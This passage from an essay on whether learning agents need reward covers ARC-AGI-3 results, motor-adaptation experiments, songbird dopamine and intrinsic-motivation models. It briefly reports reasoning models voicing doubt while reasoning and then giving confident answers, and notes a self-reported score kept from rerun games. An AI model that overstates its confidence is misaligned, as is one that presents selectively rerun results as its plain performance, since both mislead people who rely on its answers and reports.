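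Reinforcement learning across many games can teach a network with a memory to stay or switch in this way. This training, called the outer loop, changes the network's weights, which the designer then freezes. In a new game, the agent still needs only one pull to find the right lever, because it remembers the result and acts on it. This inner loop changes only the memory. Groups at DeepMind and at Berkeley and OpenAI demonstrated the effect in 2016 on problems of this type.

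The inner loop doesn't have to use reward. If a lamp lit up above the lever that gives reward, the outer loop would teach the network to look at the lamp. A language model that follows written advice may be doing something similar. After training, it can learn from a sentence without reward, even if reward taught it to do so.

But imitation can produce the same inner loop. A network trained to predict the moves of a player who switches after every miss has to learn the switching rule. Ordinary text also contains many passages where the reader must pick up a pattern and continue it. So when a model learns a new task with its weights fixed, we can't tell from that alone which outer loop gave it the ability.

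In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes doubts that imitation can teach a model to keep learning, and he defends the view that language models have limitations that human learning does not. A commenter replied that if continual changes to the weights gave a model some missing quality, a frozen copy could probably keep most of it. The disagreement matters most for long tasks, where an agent has to build on weeks of learning, not just one conversation.

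### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that tests this kind of learning. At each step, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules, what the objects are or how to win. People can solve every game, and the score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number people needed on their first try.

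When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

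Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports newer scores from December:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In its notes in the Standard harness, it invented a shorthand for each game's objects and rules and used it to write plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for fighting and predicting patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw.

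Within a single game, this is the best evidence so far for the strong claim. The agent writes rules, tests them against its observations and revises them, and the only success signal it gets is sparse. The games are also unfamiliar, which answers at least part of the complaint about poor transfer. (They are still small worlds with fixed rules, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.)

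Astra's high score isn't evidence that an agent could learn to investigate puzzles without reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and two different accounts of how it learned both predict a high score. Someone who agrees with Byrnes can say that Astra learned from human text how people investigate a puzzle, and that reward made it do so more reliably. Someone who thinks the skill came mostly from reward can say that Astra learned to investigate by practising on large numbers of checkable tasks.

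The rise from 0.51% doesn't show how much skill comes from reward either, because harnesses changed along with models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history.

A written procedure can matter even more. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the official test, with the same weights. The higher figure is self-reported, and Zeng and colleagues reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result. Even so, a gap that large suggests the model already had most of the necessary abilities and lacked a good method for using them. People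 wrote that method, though the model wrote the rules of each game. Extra components don't always help, however. One of three teams that ARC Prize (2026) congratulated in its first milestone contest got its best score with all of them switched off.

To separate the explanations, someone would have to run one model on the same hidden games, with the same harness, before and after its reward training. A base model that has never practised following instructions might fail for that reason alone, so it would first need some demonstrations from people, not from a model that had itself learned from reward. Outsiders can't run this test on Astra, but they may be able to run it on open models, since Faisal reports that the winning entries in the 2026 competition are open source and run offline, and the best of them scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

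## Knowing a rule and acting on it

The case for replacing reward with heuristics assumes that an agent that can state a good rule will also follow it. That assumption is at least partly right, since GEPA's prompts improved a language model's results. But both people and language models sometimes know exactly what to do and still do something else.

### A strategy that stopped working

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, gave people a perfect rule for a simple task. Participants turned their wrists to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets spaced 45° apart on a circle. After some practice, the computer began to rotate every cursor movement 45° counterclockwise, so participants hit the neighbouring target instead. After two misses, the experimenters explained the rotation and told them to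 aim at the next target clockwise, which would cancel it exactly.

The strategy worked at once, but then the errors came back and grew. The cursor drifted from the correct target towards the one participants were aiming at. They all said afterwards that this was frustrating. None had realised that they were getting better at hitting the target they aimed at.

Mazzoni and Krakauer explain the drift as unconscious adaptation. If the correct target lies at 0° and clockwise angles are positive, it works like this (the 10° is invented):

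1. The participant aims at 45°, and the brain predicts that the cursor will go there.
2. The rotation takes the cursor to 0°. The participant has hit the correct target, but the cursor is 45° away from the prediction.
3. The brain adjusts the movement to reduce this difference, say by 10°. When the participant aims at 45°, the hand now goes to 55°.
4. The rotation takes the cursor to 10°, and the participant misses.

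When participants dropped the strategy and aimed straight at the correct target, they missed by an average of 19° rather than the full 45°, so they had adapted to part of the rotation without meaning to. They also kept making errors in the opposite direction after the experimenters switched the rotation off. Aiming at the neighbouring target with no rotation had no such aftereffect, so the strategy alone didn't cause it. A second group, which had no strategy, adapted at about the same rate over the first 24 movements. But the two groups had only 18 people in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

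Mazzoni and Krakauer's conclusion that the motor system overrides an explicit strategy seems too strong. When Taylor and Ivry (2011) trained participants for longer in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, the drift away from the target reversed after about 100 trials. Participants eventually hit the target again, apparently by changing their strategy to offset the adaptation.

This adaptation is error correction, not learning from reward. It began while participants were hitting the target, when a reward for hits would have given them no reason to change anything. The experiment therefore shows that a second learning process can undo a correct rule, not that people need reward, and it doesn't support the weak, middle or strong claim. A robot could have the same problem if it follows a written rule while its low-level controller keeps recalibrating.

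### Measuring the strategy and the adaptation separately

In *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014) used the same 45° rotation but didn't tell participants about it. Two of the four groups saw a ring of numbered landmarks around the target and, before each movement, said which number they would aim at. The stated aim measures the explicit part of learning, and the difference between it and the actual movement measures the implicit part. If someone aims 20° to one side and their hand goes 43° to the same side, the implicit part is 23°.

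Participants made large, erratic changes to their aim at first, and were more likely to change it after a miss. The implicit part grew slowly and steadily. After 320 trials, it had reached 26° for people who saw the cursor only at the end of each movement and 34° for people who saw it throughout. Taylor and colleagues argue that people change their aim because the cursor misses the target, and adapt implicitly because it misses the place they aimed at.

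These figures assume that the two parts add up. To check this, the researchers removed the cursor and asked participants to aim straight at the target. Their hands were off by about 22° and 26°, less than the subtraction implied, and for individual people the two measures agreed only weakly. Taylor and colleagues attribute most of the gap to adaptation fading without feedback. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that strategy and adaptation compete because both respond to errors in the task. This also counts against Mazzoni and Krakauer's view that adaptation is independent of strategy.

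The participants found a useful aim by watching where their attempts landed. They earned a point for each hit but saw only a total at the end of each block. This gives the strong claim some support, but the task was very easy because they had only one quantity to find and could see how far, and in which direction, each attempt missed.

A harder test is a task in which reward might shape people's movements without any thought. People hear a pleasant ding if their movement passes through a hidden zone and a buzz if it doesn't. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews such experiments. When the zone gradually moves, people follow it. But when the experimenters told people to stop using a strategy and reach straight for the visible target, only a small part of the learning remained. Doing a second task at the same time also severely disrupted learning.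 So people mostly learned by deliberate strategy, even when their only feedback was a hit or a miss. That fits the strong claim if the ding counts as a check on the goal, but the brain could also have used the ding as a reward to choose between strategies.

Tsay and colleagues list further differences between the two kinds of learning in rotation tasks:

| | Explicit strategy | Implicit adaptation |
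|---|---|---|
| Larger rotation | People compensate more | Compensation stays much the same |
| Planning time | Longer for larger rotations | Short for all rotations |
| Same rotation met again | Learning improves | Learning weakens |
| Other targets | Carries over widely | Carries over only near the practised aim |
| Delayed feedback | Still works | Depends on prompt feedback |

A strategy is therefore more flexible, but it takes time and attention. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) tested whether adaptation would take over with enough practice, and found that it still levelled off over five days. So if a strategy becomes effortless, this kind of adaptation is probably not the reason.

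### What H.M. learned

The patient known as H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he watched his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember doing it before. Many neuroscientists concluded that motor skill does not depend on knowing facts.

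Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. heard the instructions again each day and could use them while he worked. They cite a later experiment in which amnesic patients learned to use unfamiliar tools. The patients improved from day to day, but only because the experimenters explained the tools again every time. On Stanley and Krakauer's account, such patients keep "motor acuity", meaning smoother and less variable movement, but not the knowledge of which movement to make.

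Tsay and colleagues suggest that H.M. may have used explicit strategies within each session. Judging by verbal reports, strategies account for over 90% of learning in people without amnesia when a cursor moves in mirror image. Ordinary adaptation would hinder these people. If a mirrored cursor strays to the left, the hand has to move left to bring it back, but the usual correction to the right makes the error larger.

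This makes H.M.'s progress harder to explain, because he forgot his strategies and adaptation should have worked against him. Motor acuity may explain it. Either way, he could see when his pencil left the outline, so he learned from visible errors and not from a reward. His case is evidence that practice can improve how someone carries out an instruction even if they forget the instruction, but it doesn't support any of the three claims.

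### How false advice distorts learning from reward

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) studied how instructions affect learning from reward. The experimenters gave participants false information about options that paid off with different probabilities, then had them choose between those options. Earlier research had shown that people may keep following instructions even when doing so leads to worse results.

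False advice could do this by giving the recommended option an initial advantage, which experience would gradually reduce, or by changing how much people learn from each outcome. According to *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, studies of instructions and advice favour a change in how people process outcomes.

An invented example shows why this is worse. Suppose the recommended option pays 1 on 40% of trials and nothing on the rest. The learner uses the same update as the bicycle agent, but with a step size of 0.3 after a win, which agrees with the advice, and 0.1 after a loss. The estimate $Q$ settles where the average gains and losses balance:

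$$0.4 \times 0.3\,(1-Q) = 0.6 \times 0.1\,Q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q \approx 0.67$$

If another option pays 1 on 60% of trials and the learner treats that option's wins and losses equally, its estimate of the option's value settles around 0.60. The learner keeps preferring the worse option however long it practises.

*The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* reports that accurate advice can significantly improve learning from reward. But an agent that takes advice seriously may also have trouble noticing when the advice is bad.

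This matters for the middle claim because selecting heuristics by score fails if a heuristic affects how the agent interprets the scores meant to test it. GEPA largely avoids this problem because its evaluation is separate from the prompt being tested, but an agent that grades its own attempts has less protection.

### Goals that act as rewards

Juechems and Summerfield propose that people compute a reward from their progress towards a desired state, so explicit goals may also work through the brain's reward system.

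Some evidence comes from a brain imaging experiment in which the goal was an abstract fractal picture that participants had seen only once. Such pictures could replace rewards when participants were learning what to do, and they produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. The same circuits support learning from secondary rewards, such as money, which have value because of what they lead to. Activity in prefrontal areas associated with executive control may have helped shape the signals.

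If this is right, people can turn almost any outcome into a reward by adopting it as a goal. That supports the weak claim, since nobody has to write a reward function for each new goal, but it weakens human learning as evidence for the strong claim. In the rotation experiment, hitting the target may have produced an internal reward that strengthened the strategy. However, the imaging shows only that reward-like signals accompany this learning, so the learning might not depend on them. An artificial agent also might not work the same way.

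### Language models that don't take their own advice

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models act on rules they can state. The model gets 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a set of buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own fixed average. It has to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many presses on bad ones.

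A standard rule for this problem, called upper confidence bound or UCB, adds a bonus for buttons the agent has rarely tried. A simple version scores each button as

$$\text{average payout so far} + \sqrt{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it. A button that has averaged 0.6 over nine presses scores 0.93. One that paid 0.4 on its only press scores 1.4, so the agent should try it again. A button the agent has never pressed takes priority over all the others.

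The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried instead of exploring.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and both got more reward afterwards. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried about 40% of them before training. That share fell at first during training, but ended 12 percentage points higher. The researchers say that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. But the 87% and 21% figures are for the larger model before any such training, so they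 don't show how far reward would close its gap.

Two methods also helped without training the model on reward. Forcing the 27-billion-parameter model to try every button once at the start made it perform almost as well as the UCB rule. It could therefore choose well once it had the information, and its main failing was in collecting it. Training the smallest model to imitate the UCB rule's choices also brought it close to the rule's performance. During reinforcement learning, adding a reward of 1 for each untried button the model pressed raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

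Models did better when they wrote out their reasoning, even though they didn't always follow it. Without written reasoning, models of all three sizes tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons, and reinforcement learning barely raised the smallest model to the level it had reached with written reasoning and no training.

The gap between knowing a rule and acting on it is evidence against the middle and strong claims for these models, because both claims require an agent that acts on what it has worked out. But two of the most effective remedies, imitation and a hand-written rule that the software enforces, didn't involve training on reward. So the result is better evidence that models need some help following rules than that the help has to be reward.

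Gemma 2 is also small and old by current standards. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing its own rules and acting on them, which it could hardly have done if it usually ignored its own conclusions.

Other evidence suggests that the problem persisted in models trained to reason. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, which discusses skills for managing and checking one's own thinking, Herd (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of whether models decline to answer questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information. Models trained to reason often did worse on it than models without that training, and they sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a confident answer. This may be a side effect of rewarding only correct answers, since a model then gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know.

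Herd also describes a study by Kargupta and colleagues (2025) that compared 18 models with people thinking aloud as they worked on the same problems. The models could use helpful habits, such as checking their progress, but often didn't unless prompted. Telling a model which kind of thinking to use helped substantially in some cases and did harm almost as often. Herd guesses that newer models are somewhat better but still have many of these weaknesses.

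### Whether experts follow rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that learners need rules but experts do not. In a passage that Stanley and Krakauer quote, he writes that "rules are like training wheels", which a cyclist needs at first and must eventually set aside. On his view, an expert has learned to tell thousands of special cases apart and simply sees what to do in each. He rejects the idea that experts still follow the old rules unconsciously, which he compares to supposing that the training wheels have become invisible. Some evidence supports him, since experts can perform worse when they pay attention to each step.

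The usual reply is that rules become automatic with repetition. Herd gives the example of someone who deliberately thinks "I should look for errors in my setup" when solving maths problems. With practice the thought becomes faster, more compressed and harder to notice, and the person may eventually forget having learned it. Rule compilation in ACT-R shows that a program can make this kind of change. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard similarly describes people learning successful conscious plans as fast, unconscious responses, which they can then use as parts of new plans.

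If this is right, an expert who can't state a rule may still be using one. But that doesn't prove Dreyfus wrong, because ACT-R's compiled rules are so specific that an agent with thousands of them might look just like one that had learned thousands of special cases.

The two accounts predict different mistakes, though real experts probably make both kinds. An expert whose skill came from a compiled rule should go wrong where the rule was wrong, as in ACT-R's DC-10 example, while one who learned from cases should go wrong in situations unlike the cases they learned from.

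Stanley and Krakauer raise a different objection, that experts keep using knowledge while they perform. A tennis player preparing a groundstroke may see where the opponent is standing and play a drop shot instead. Skilled people can also make mistakes on purpose, as when a clown trips at the right moment. If expertise were only a trained response to what one sees, they argue, a tennis champion would be skilled at tennis only in the way H.M. was skilled at mirror drawing.

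The objection is persuasive against the idea that experts stop thinking, but it is weaker evidence that they follow rules they could state. Dreyfus could reply that noticing the opponent's position is the kind of perception he means. Stanley and Krakauer also count things a person can't put into words as knowledge. They describe a boxer who can't explain how to fight a left-hander but can swing his fists and say "this is how". That may well be knowledge, but the boxer couldn't consult it as a conscious heuristic or write it down for someone else.

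Herd adds that much of the skill in using a rule is remembering it at the right moment. He thinks people learn this largely from reward, through the same brain mechanisms that learn to stop a movement likely to end badly, though he admits that nobody knows exactly how people learn such skills. If he is right, the middle claim is too narrow for people, because reward would also teach them when to apply a heuristic they had already chosen. The experiments with Gemma 2 suggest that a program can sometimes determine when a rule is applied without using reward, since making the model try every button first fixed most of the problem.

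## Choosing what to practise and for how long

An agent that reliably follows good rules still has to decide which skills to work on and when to stop. This is the fourth job of reward, and Byrnes argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* that a single reward signal can't do it while also training the skill. He asks the reader to design the brain of a bird that learns from reward what to do. The brain already contains a fixed mechanism that judges how good a song sounds, and the designer has to choose a reward that will make the bird sing well.

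Giving a bird more reward when its song sounds better trains the song, but it also discourages practice in beginners, which need it most. The bird has to choose between singing and other activities, such as looking for food, and a beginner gets so little reward from singing that it goes off to forage. Reversing the reward would keep the beginner practising but teach it to sing badly.

Byrnes goes through five remedies:

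1. Reward improvement. A bird that improves very slowly would then get almost nothing from practice, although singing matters so much that it should keep going.
2. Give the bird the goal "I want to be able to sing well". Byrnes doubts that most birds can have such a complicated thought. Even if they could, their genes would need some way to pick out that thought and mark it as desirable.
3. Stop using reward to choose actions. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning is too useful in a complex, changing world to give up.
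4. Rewrite the bird's memory of each practice session so that it seems more rewarding in hindsight. He doubts that anyone could build this without side effects.
5. Use two signals. The part of the brain that controls the voice gets more reward when the song sounds better, and the part that decides whether to practise gets more when it sounds worse.

Byrnes accepts only the last. It works because the part that decides whether to practise doesn't choose the notes, so it can't raise its own reward by spoiling the song. But he doesn't discuss the drawback that a bird that could never learn to sing would get the most reward for practising, and so would never stop. Rewarding improvement would at least let that bird give up.

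His objection to the goal "I want to be able to sing well" applies mostly to birds. A designer can put a goal into an artificial agent directly, without relying on genes to identify the right thought. The agent would still have to represent how well it sings and predict how practice will change that.

### What dopamine does in zebra finches

Byrnes writes that evolution found exactly this two-signal solution, and he cites work on zebra finches. The evidence supports about half of that.

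A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, then practises on his own until he can copy it. Nobody rewards him for getting closer. *Correctness is its own reward* argues that such a learner must construct a reward internally, presumably by comparing what he hears with what he wants to hear. If so, the memorised song is much like an explicit goal, and the bird derives his reward from it, which fits the weak claim.

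*A hypothesis for basal ganglia-dependent reinforcement learning in the songbird* (Fee and Goldberg, 2011) proposes how such a reward could train the song. One circuit adds variation to each attempt. The basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in learning from reward, then use a signal computed in the brain to bias the variation towards better versions. Dopamine, the chemical that carries reward signals in many animals, probably provides this signal. *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird* (Chen and Goldberg, 2020) says that when a singing bird unexpectedly hits the right note, its dopamine neurons respond the way a thirsty monkey's do when it unexpectedly gets juice.

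Later experiments support this account of how finches learn to sing. Kasdin and Duffy (2025) summarise work on adult finches in which researchers activated dopamine terminals in the song circuit whenever a syllable came out high, and the birds began to sing it higher. The review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young finches copy their tutors poorly if they lack dopamine in Area X, the part of the basal ganglia that deals with song. In *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) studied dopamine in young finches during ordinary practice, using a machine learning model to score thousands of attempts (*A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off*, Duke Today, 2025). *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (Xiao and Roberts,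 2026) reports that recent studies following young birds over time found that dopamine in this circuit tracks the quality of individual syllables.

The song signal also seems to be separate from other rewards, as Byrnes needs it to be. His earlier essay *Big picture of phasic dopamine* quotes a summary of a 2016 experiment on dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain. Fewer than 15% of them connected to the song circuit, and those carried the signals about how well the bird was singing. Most of the neurons that connected to other movement areas carried no such signal. (Byrnes added a notice to the essay in 2023 saying that it has important errors, mostly about which parts of the brain do what.)

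None of this evidence concerns the decision to practise. Fee and Goldberg's hypothesis is about how a bird improves its song, and the passages Byrnes takes from them are about how the circuit is wired and how it tracks its place in the song.

Other work suggests that singing is rewarding in itself. *Context-Dependent Links between Song Production and Opioid-Mediated Analgesia in Male European Starlings* reports that male zebra finches and starlings come to prefer places where they have sung without directing the song at a listener. In *Endogenous opioids facilitate intrinsically-rewarded birdsong*, Stevenson, Piepenburg and colleagues (2020) found that an opioid drug made birds sing more in this kind of setting, and they link the reward to a different brain area, the medial preoptic nucleus. So finches may well have a separate reward signal for the act of singing.

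It is still unclear whether that signal grows as the song gets worse. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021) found in *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression* that birds were more motivated to sing after a period when they couldn't. That resembles hunger, which depends on the time since the last meal and not on how good the meal was.

Xiao and Roberts provide a little evidence against Byrnes. They used light to block dopamine in the song circuit of 17 adult finches for a tenth of a second at a time. The song deteriorated in 7 of the 10 birds whose dopamine was blocked near the start or end of the song's repeated phrase, but in only 1 of the 7 whose dopamine was blocked in the middle. Some birds eventually lost nearly all the syllables they had learned. Yet the eight birds whose songs deteriorated sang about as often as before. If a worse song made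 practice more rewarding, we would expect them to sing more. But eight birds is a small sample, and adults may not respond to a bad song as young learners do.

### Rewarding progress

Robotics researchers have often used the first remedy that Byrnes rejects, an intrinsic reward for learning progress (the rate at which the agent's performance is improving). *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (Péré, Sigaud and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to 1991 and reports that robots which practised wherever they expected to improve most have learned to move around, handle soft objects and use one tool to get another.

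Suppose a robot can practise three tasks and chooses the one at which it is improving fastest. Over its recent attempts, its success rate has risen from 95% to 96% at stacking blocks and from 30% to 45% at pouring water, but has stayed at 0% at opening a locked box. The robot therefore practises pouring until its progress levels off, then moves on. It wastes little time on tasks that it has mastered or can't do, without having to be told which ones those are.

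Progress is hard to measure, however, because small samples are as noisy here as in GEPA's validation tests. If the robot succeeds half the time and compares two sets of ten attempts, the difference has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so the robot would usually miss a real gain of five points.

Byrnes's slow learner also remains a problem, which a dopamine signal like the one found in finches wouldn't solve. Suppose a bird compares each attempt with the score it expects, then moves that expectation a tenth of the way towards the actual score. If its song improves by 0.2 points per attempt, each attempt will eventually beat its expectation by 2 points. If improvement slows to 0.01 points per attempt, this pleasant surprise shrinks to 0.1 points. A bird that practised only for such surprises would lose interest, even if thousands more attempts would make it an excellent singer.

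### Planning to become more competent

*Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning* (Xiang and Gershman, 2025) describes an agent that practises without any reward for improvement. The agent includes its own competence in its description of the current state, so when planning, it can consider what it will be able to do later.

At each step, the agent picks a task of difficulty $d$ and an effort $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If its competence is $c$, its chance of success is

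$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-k(c\varepsilon-d)]}$$

so it succeeds half the time when competence times effort equals the difficulty. Harder tasks pay more, and effort has a cost:

$$r = dP - \alpha\varepsilon$$

Competence then grows to

$$c' = c + \beta\varepsilon\exp\!\left[-\frac{(c-d)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

In the simulations, $k$ is 2, $\alpha$ is 0.2, $\beta$ is 2 and $\sigma$ is 1. At full effort, a task that exactly matches the agent's competence raises it by 2 points, while a task 3 points too easy or too hard raises it by about 0.02.

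Take an agent with a competence of 10 that makes a full effort. A task of difficulty 8.5 pays about 7.90 on average and raises competence to 10.65. A task of difficulty 9.5 pays only about 6.75, because the agent fails more often, but it raises competence to 11.76. Suppose difficulties come in steps of 1, and that after this first choice the agent always takes the task that pays most at once:

| Step | Difficulty (easier start) | Reward | Difficulty (harder start) | Reward |
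|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 7.90 | 9.5 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 8.43 | 10.5 | 9.53 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 9.40 | 11.5 | 10.28 |

With Xiang and Gershman's discount of 0.9, starting with the harder task is worth 23.6 over three steps, and starting with the easier one is worth 23.1. Over two steps, the easier start is still slightly ahead. An agent that looks three steps ahead therefore chooses the harder task, even though it maximises only task reward.

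Xiang and Gershman compared this planner with an agent whose reward includes its improvement:

$$r = w(c'-c) + (1-w)(dP-\alpha\varepsilon)$$

They set the weight $w$ to 0.5 and simulated 50 steps. The results for both agents broadly matched several studies in which students learned less when their tasks were too hard, too easy, or didn't get harder as the students improved. A short-sighted agent improved less, and one that believed its competence was fixed hardly improved.

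Two further simulations showed how the designs differ. In one, success at any task above a certain difficulty earned a reward of 100, and easier tasks earned nothing. The planner improved until it could earn the reward and then stopped, while the agent with the bonus kept improving. Xiang and Gershman compare this with a field experiment in which students who received a one-time award for perfect attendance went to school less the following month. The comparison is inexact because the simulated agent's competence can't fall.

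The other simulation concerned discouragement. With a discount of 0.5, the planner worked towards a reward that began at difficulty 15 but not towards one that began at 50. With a discount of 0.9, it worked towards both. This is because going from a competence of 10 to 50 takes at least 20 steps, and a reward of 100 that far away is worth about 0.0001 with a discount of 0.5 and 12 with a discount of 0.9, while each step of full effort carries a penalty of 0.2. A planner can therefore persist as Byrnes's slow learner should, but only if it gives enough weight to distant rewards.

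The comparison makes intrinsic reward look worse than it needs to because Xiang and Gershman multiplied the improvement term by the largest possible reward, which is nearly 100 with these settings. For the task of difficulty 8.5, improvement then contributes more than 60 and the task itself about 8. They say that without this multiplication, the two agents behave almost identically unless $w$ is 1. So the simulations are evidence only against a very large reward for improvement.

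The planner's designers also wrote the task reward, which it still maximises, and gave it the exact rule by which its competence grows and an accurate measure of its current competence. Xiang and Gershman tested it only in simulation, comparing its behaviour with patterns in published studies. A robot would have to practise to learn how practice affects its skills. The result therefore supports none of the three claims. It does show that an agent with a good model of its own learning needs no separate reward for practising, which makes the goal "I want to be able to sing well" more feasible for a machine than Byrnes found it for a bird.

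### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

An agent that can't look ahead may still benefit from a bonus for gaining competence. Suppose the agent in the table considers only the next step, but its designer adds 2 points of reward for each point of competence gained. The task of difficulty 8.5 is now worth 7.90 + 1.30 = 9.20, and the harder one is worth 6.75 + 3.53 = 10.28. The agent therefore starts with the harder task, as the far-sighted planner would, and earns more task reward overall, which is all its designer cares about.

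In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto described the general form of this idea, now known as the optimal reward problem. (Singh later helped write *Reward is enough*.) They separate the designer's objective from the reward the agent learns from. If $F$ measures how well a lifetime of behaviour meets the designer's objective, the best reward for an agent $A$ is

$$R^* = \arg\max_R\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\text{lifetime of } A \text{ with reward } R)\right]$$

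where the average covers all the environments the agent might face. If the agent could plan perfectly and knew its environment, the designer could do no better than to use the objective itself as the reward. A limited agent may do better with a reward that makes up for its limits.

Potential-based shaping adds a bonus to help an agent learn, but leaves the best policy unchanged. An optimal reward may change which policy is best in theory, because the designer judges the reward by how the agent actually behaves. To find such a reward, the designer may have to run the agent through many lifetimes with each candidate.

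Xiang and Gershman mention a suggestion, from later work by Singh and colleagues, that intrinsic rewards evolved to speed up learning where outside rewards are rare. On that view, a finch may enjoy singing because it can't work out that practice will help it attract a mate.

### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can also practise without any task reward by choosing its own goals. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) describes software that hides an environment's reward from the agent. Before each attempt, the agent picks something it could observe, such as a square on a grid, and tries to reach it. It learns with a standard value-learning algorithm and hindsight relabelling.

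They compared three ways of picking goals. One picks at random, and another favours places the agent has rarely visited, with a weight of

$$w_N = \frac{1}{(p+0.01)^n}$$

where $p$ is the share of all its steps that the agent has spent there. If $n$ is 1, a place with 1% of the steps gets a weight of 50 and a place with 19% gets 5, so the agent picks the rarely visited place ten times as often. The third method favours goals that the agent reaches at some intermediate rate, on the reasoning that it should learn some goals fairly well before moving on to others.

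On a small grid with a cliff, all three methods found the best route slightly faster than the same algorithm did with the normal reward. The agent fell off the cliff more often early in training because it never received the penalty for falling. On Frozen Lake, where the ice makes the agent slip, picking goals at random or by novelty reached a similar score but took two to three times as long.

Favouring goals with intermediate success rates worked worse on the ice. Because the agent slips, even the best policy reaches some squares only part of the time. If that success rate is close to the target rate, the agent keeps practising a goal it has already mastered. Rewarding learning progress would avoid this problem, because progress on a mastered goal falls to zero.

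The hardest test was a version of the mountain car problem with a low hill and a taller one. The agent with reward reached the taller hill in two of eight runs, and learned to do so more consistently in one of those. The agents with their own goals reached it sooner but didn't keep the ability. Part of the difficulty was that each goal specified a speed as well as a position, though reaching the top at any speed would have counted as success.

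In both harder environments, the agent's success at any single goal rose and fell during training, while its average over many goals was steadier. Åström and colleagues attribute this to the agent giving all goals equal value. An agent that will later have to do one particular job therefore needs a way to identify which skills to protect. The experiments support the weak claim in small environments, since the agent learned without anyone writing a task reward. However, it still learned from numbers that recorded whether it had reached each goal.

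The designer may also have to decide what can count as a goal. Péré and colleagues point out that earlier agents of this kind chose from options that engineers had defined, such as the position of a ball. They instead trained a neural network on observations of moving objects to produce a short description of each observation. An agent controlling a simulated arm then chose goals from those descriptions, and it explored about as well as it did with hand-designed goals. Even random goals helped, because many were unlike anything the arm had done before, and trying to reach them led to new results.

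### How people choose what to practise

People often choose activities that match their abilities, and some experiments have found that learning progress influences the choice. But learning progress can be zero even while a person is getting closer to a solution. For example, someone trying combinations on a lock fails every time until it opens, but each failure rules out a combination.

In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people take account of this hidden progress. In an online game, 175 participants learned to make potions. In each of 144 rounds, they chose one of six potions, tried a sequence of ingredients and found out only whether it worked. They received no outside reward for succeeding.

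For each potion, the researchers calculated how much of the search remained:

$$1 - \frac{\text{sequences tried}}{\text{possible sequences}}$$

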